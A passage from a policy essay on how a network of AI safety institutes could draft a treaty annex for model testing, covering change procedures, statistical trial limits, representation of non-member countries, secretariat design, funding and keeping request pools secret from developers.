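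A treaty could instead use a different procedure for each kind of change to a test. The network's guidance already recommends numbering versions so that users can tell a redesign from an addition or a bug fix. The institutes could fix bugs immediately, additions could pass unless a party objected within 60 days, and a redesign could go to a vote.

A bug fix can have large effects, as Singapore's did in the network's first joint exercise, so it would be better to sort changes by their effect on results. The institutes could run the old and new versions on a fixed set of reference models, and send the change to the parties if it moved any model across the limit. Otherwise, the change could take effect at once, provided that the EU's Council had authorised such changes in advance.

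### Are technical choices political?

Critics of this division of labour could say that no line of an annex is purely technical. Even the number of trials, a statistical choice, affects how often a careful company fails. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5%, half the limit. If the annex allows no harmful answers in 300 trials, this model will fail 78% of the time. Allowing one harmful answer in 473 trials gives almost the same protection against a model at the limit, and the 0.5% model then fails 68% of the time. Larger tests would be fairer still, but they cost more, which OpenAI could bear more easily than a small company in Nairobi.

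CSIS's recommendations show that at least governments' advisers have noticed what is at stake. CSIS urged the US to lead the network partly because its work would "predominantly affect U.S. companies". It also wanted members that contributed more to have more say over the network's direction. That is a sensible way to reward effort in a research group, but it would be hard to defend in a body that writes rules for countries with little to contribute.

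The critics are right about the choices, which is a good reason not to let the institutes adopt an annex by themselves, but a weaker reason to stop them from drafting one. Delegates would face a political choice with or without the institutes' help, and they need facts about the test, such as the failure rates above, to make it knowingly. The institutes could offer three versions of the line on trials, state the cost and failure rates of each, and leave the selection to the delegates.

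Unnoticed choices are a more serious problem. Whoever writes the pool of requests decides which languages it contains, how much technical knowledge the imaginary attacker has, and whether a general explanation of how power grids work counts as harmful. An annex could contain a hidden bias, as the seismic threshold of 1960 did. For example, it could be biased against Chinese models if the graders were worse at judging answers in Mandarin. The best protection is to let people from the affected countries test the draft before anyone adopts it.

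Expert work can also be useful even when governments openly disagree with it. In 2012, Codex members adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. An independent expert committee had found those levels safe, which narrowed the argument, but the EU and China still opposed them. An AI treaty should probably require a broader majority, because a government that narrowly lost a vote on a test for its leading company might leave. The Montreal Protocol's double majority would be a better model, perhaps with separate majorities for the states that build advanced models and those that don't.

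### Turning the network into an annex author

The network would first need an assignment from the negotiators. A good one would name one danger, set a deadline and specify which choices to leave open. For the invented annex, negotiators could ask for a test of whether a model will help attack a power grid, along with the costs and failure rates of at least three possible limits.

No such negotiation exists yet, but the institutes could rehearse, as the Group of Scientific Experts did with its monitoring system. A few of them could write a complete annex for a model that anyone can download. Two institutes that had not helped to write it could then apply it without talking to the authors or to each other, since a company's lawyers would also have only the text. If one found the model above the limit and the other found it below, the text would not be ready. The network's earlier exercises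 did not test this, because the participants could sort out unclear instructions among themselves.

Countries outside the network would need a real part in the drafting. As well as having observer seats, they should be able to add requests to the pool, rerun the public part of the test and get a written answer when the drafters reject a proposal. CSIS suggested admitting only countries with a minimum level of expertise, which makes sense for membership but would exclude most states from drafting an annex that binds them. States without an institute could name an expert from elsewhere or share one with their neighbours.

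A small secretariat would have to keep the master text, record the reasons for each change and answer delegates' questions. Adan and colleagues proposed a few permanent posts, probably British and American, and one to three posts that rotate among other members. That arrangement suits a group of testers, but China would be unlikely to trust it with a treaty text. *Safer together* compares three alternatives: a secretariat that moves between countries, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an international organisation. A secretariat that moved often would be a poor choice for drafting an annex, because the staff need to remember why they wrote each line. An international organisation could offer legal immunity and a fair formula for contributions, but it might work slowly.

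The choice of organisation is also awkward, because China does not belong to the OECD and the US resists a bigger role for the UN. The simplest solution may be to place the drafting staff in the secretariat of the treaty negotiation, wherever that is. The parties would already have accepted that secretariat, and the staff could later move to the treaty's permanent one.

Three years of drafting would cost roughly $26 million, which is manageable, but the network has no fund to pay for it. Adan and colleagues suggested starting with voluntary contributions and later using a formula based on the size of each country's economy. Part of the fund should pay for experts from poorer countries, who otherwise could not take part. Adan and colleagues would also consider company money for specific projects, with strict transparency. Refusing company money would be safer for an annex, because the companies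 would be funding a test that they have to pass.

The drafters would also need rules for secret data. In line with ISED's advice on disclosure, they could publish the method, the grading rules and some sample requests, but keep the live requests secret. In Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors examine a company's sensitive data under supervision, leave a record of their access and take no copies away. Experts from each party could inspect the pool of requests in the same way.

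The institutes would find it hardest to keep their tests secret from the companies. When an institute tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record all the requests and train its next model to refuse them. The treaty could forbid this, but violations would be hard to detect. Using each request only once would be safer. At 300 requests per test, testing 20 releases a year would use up 6,000 requests, and institute staff would have to write the replacements.
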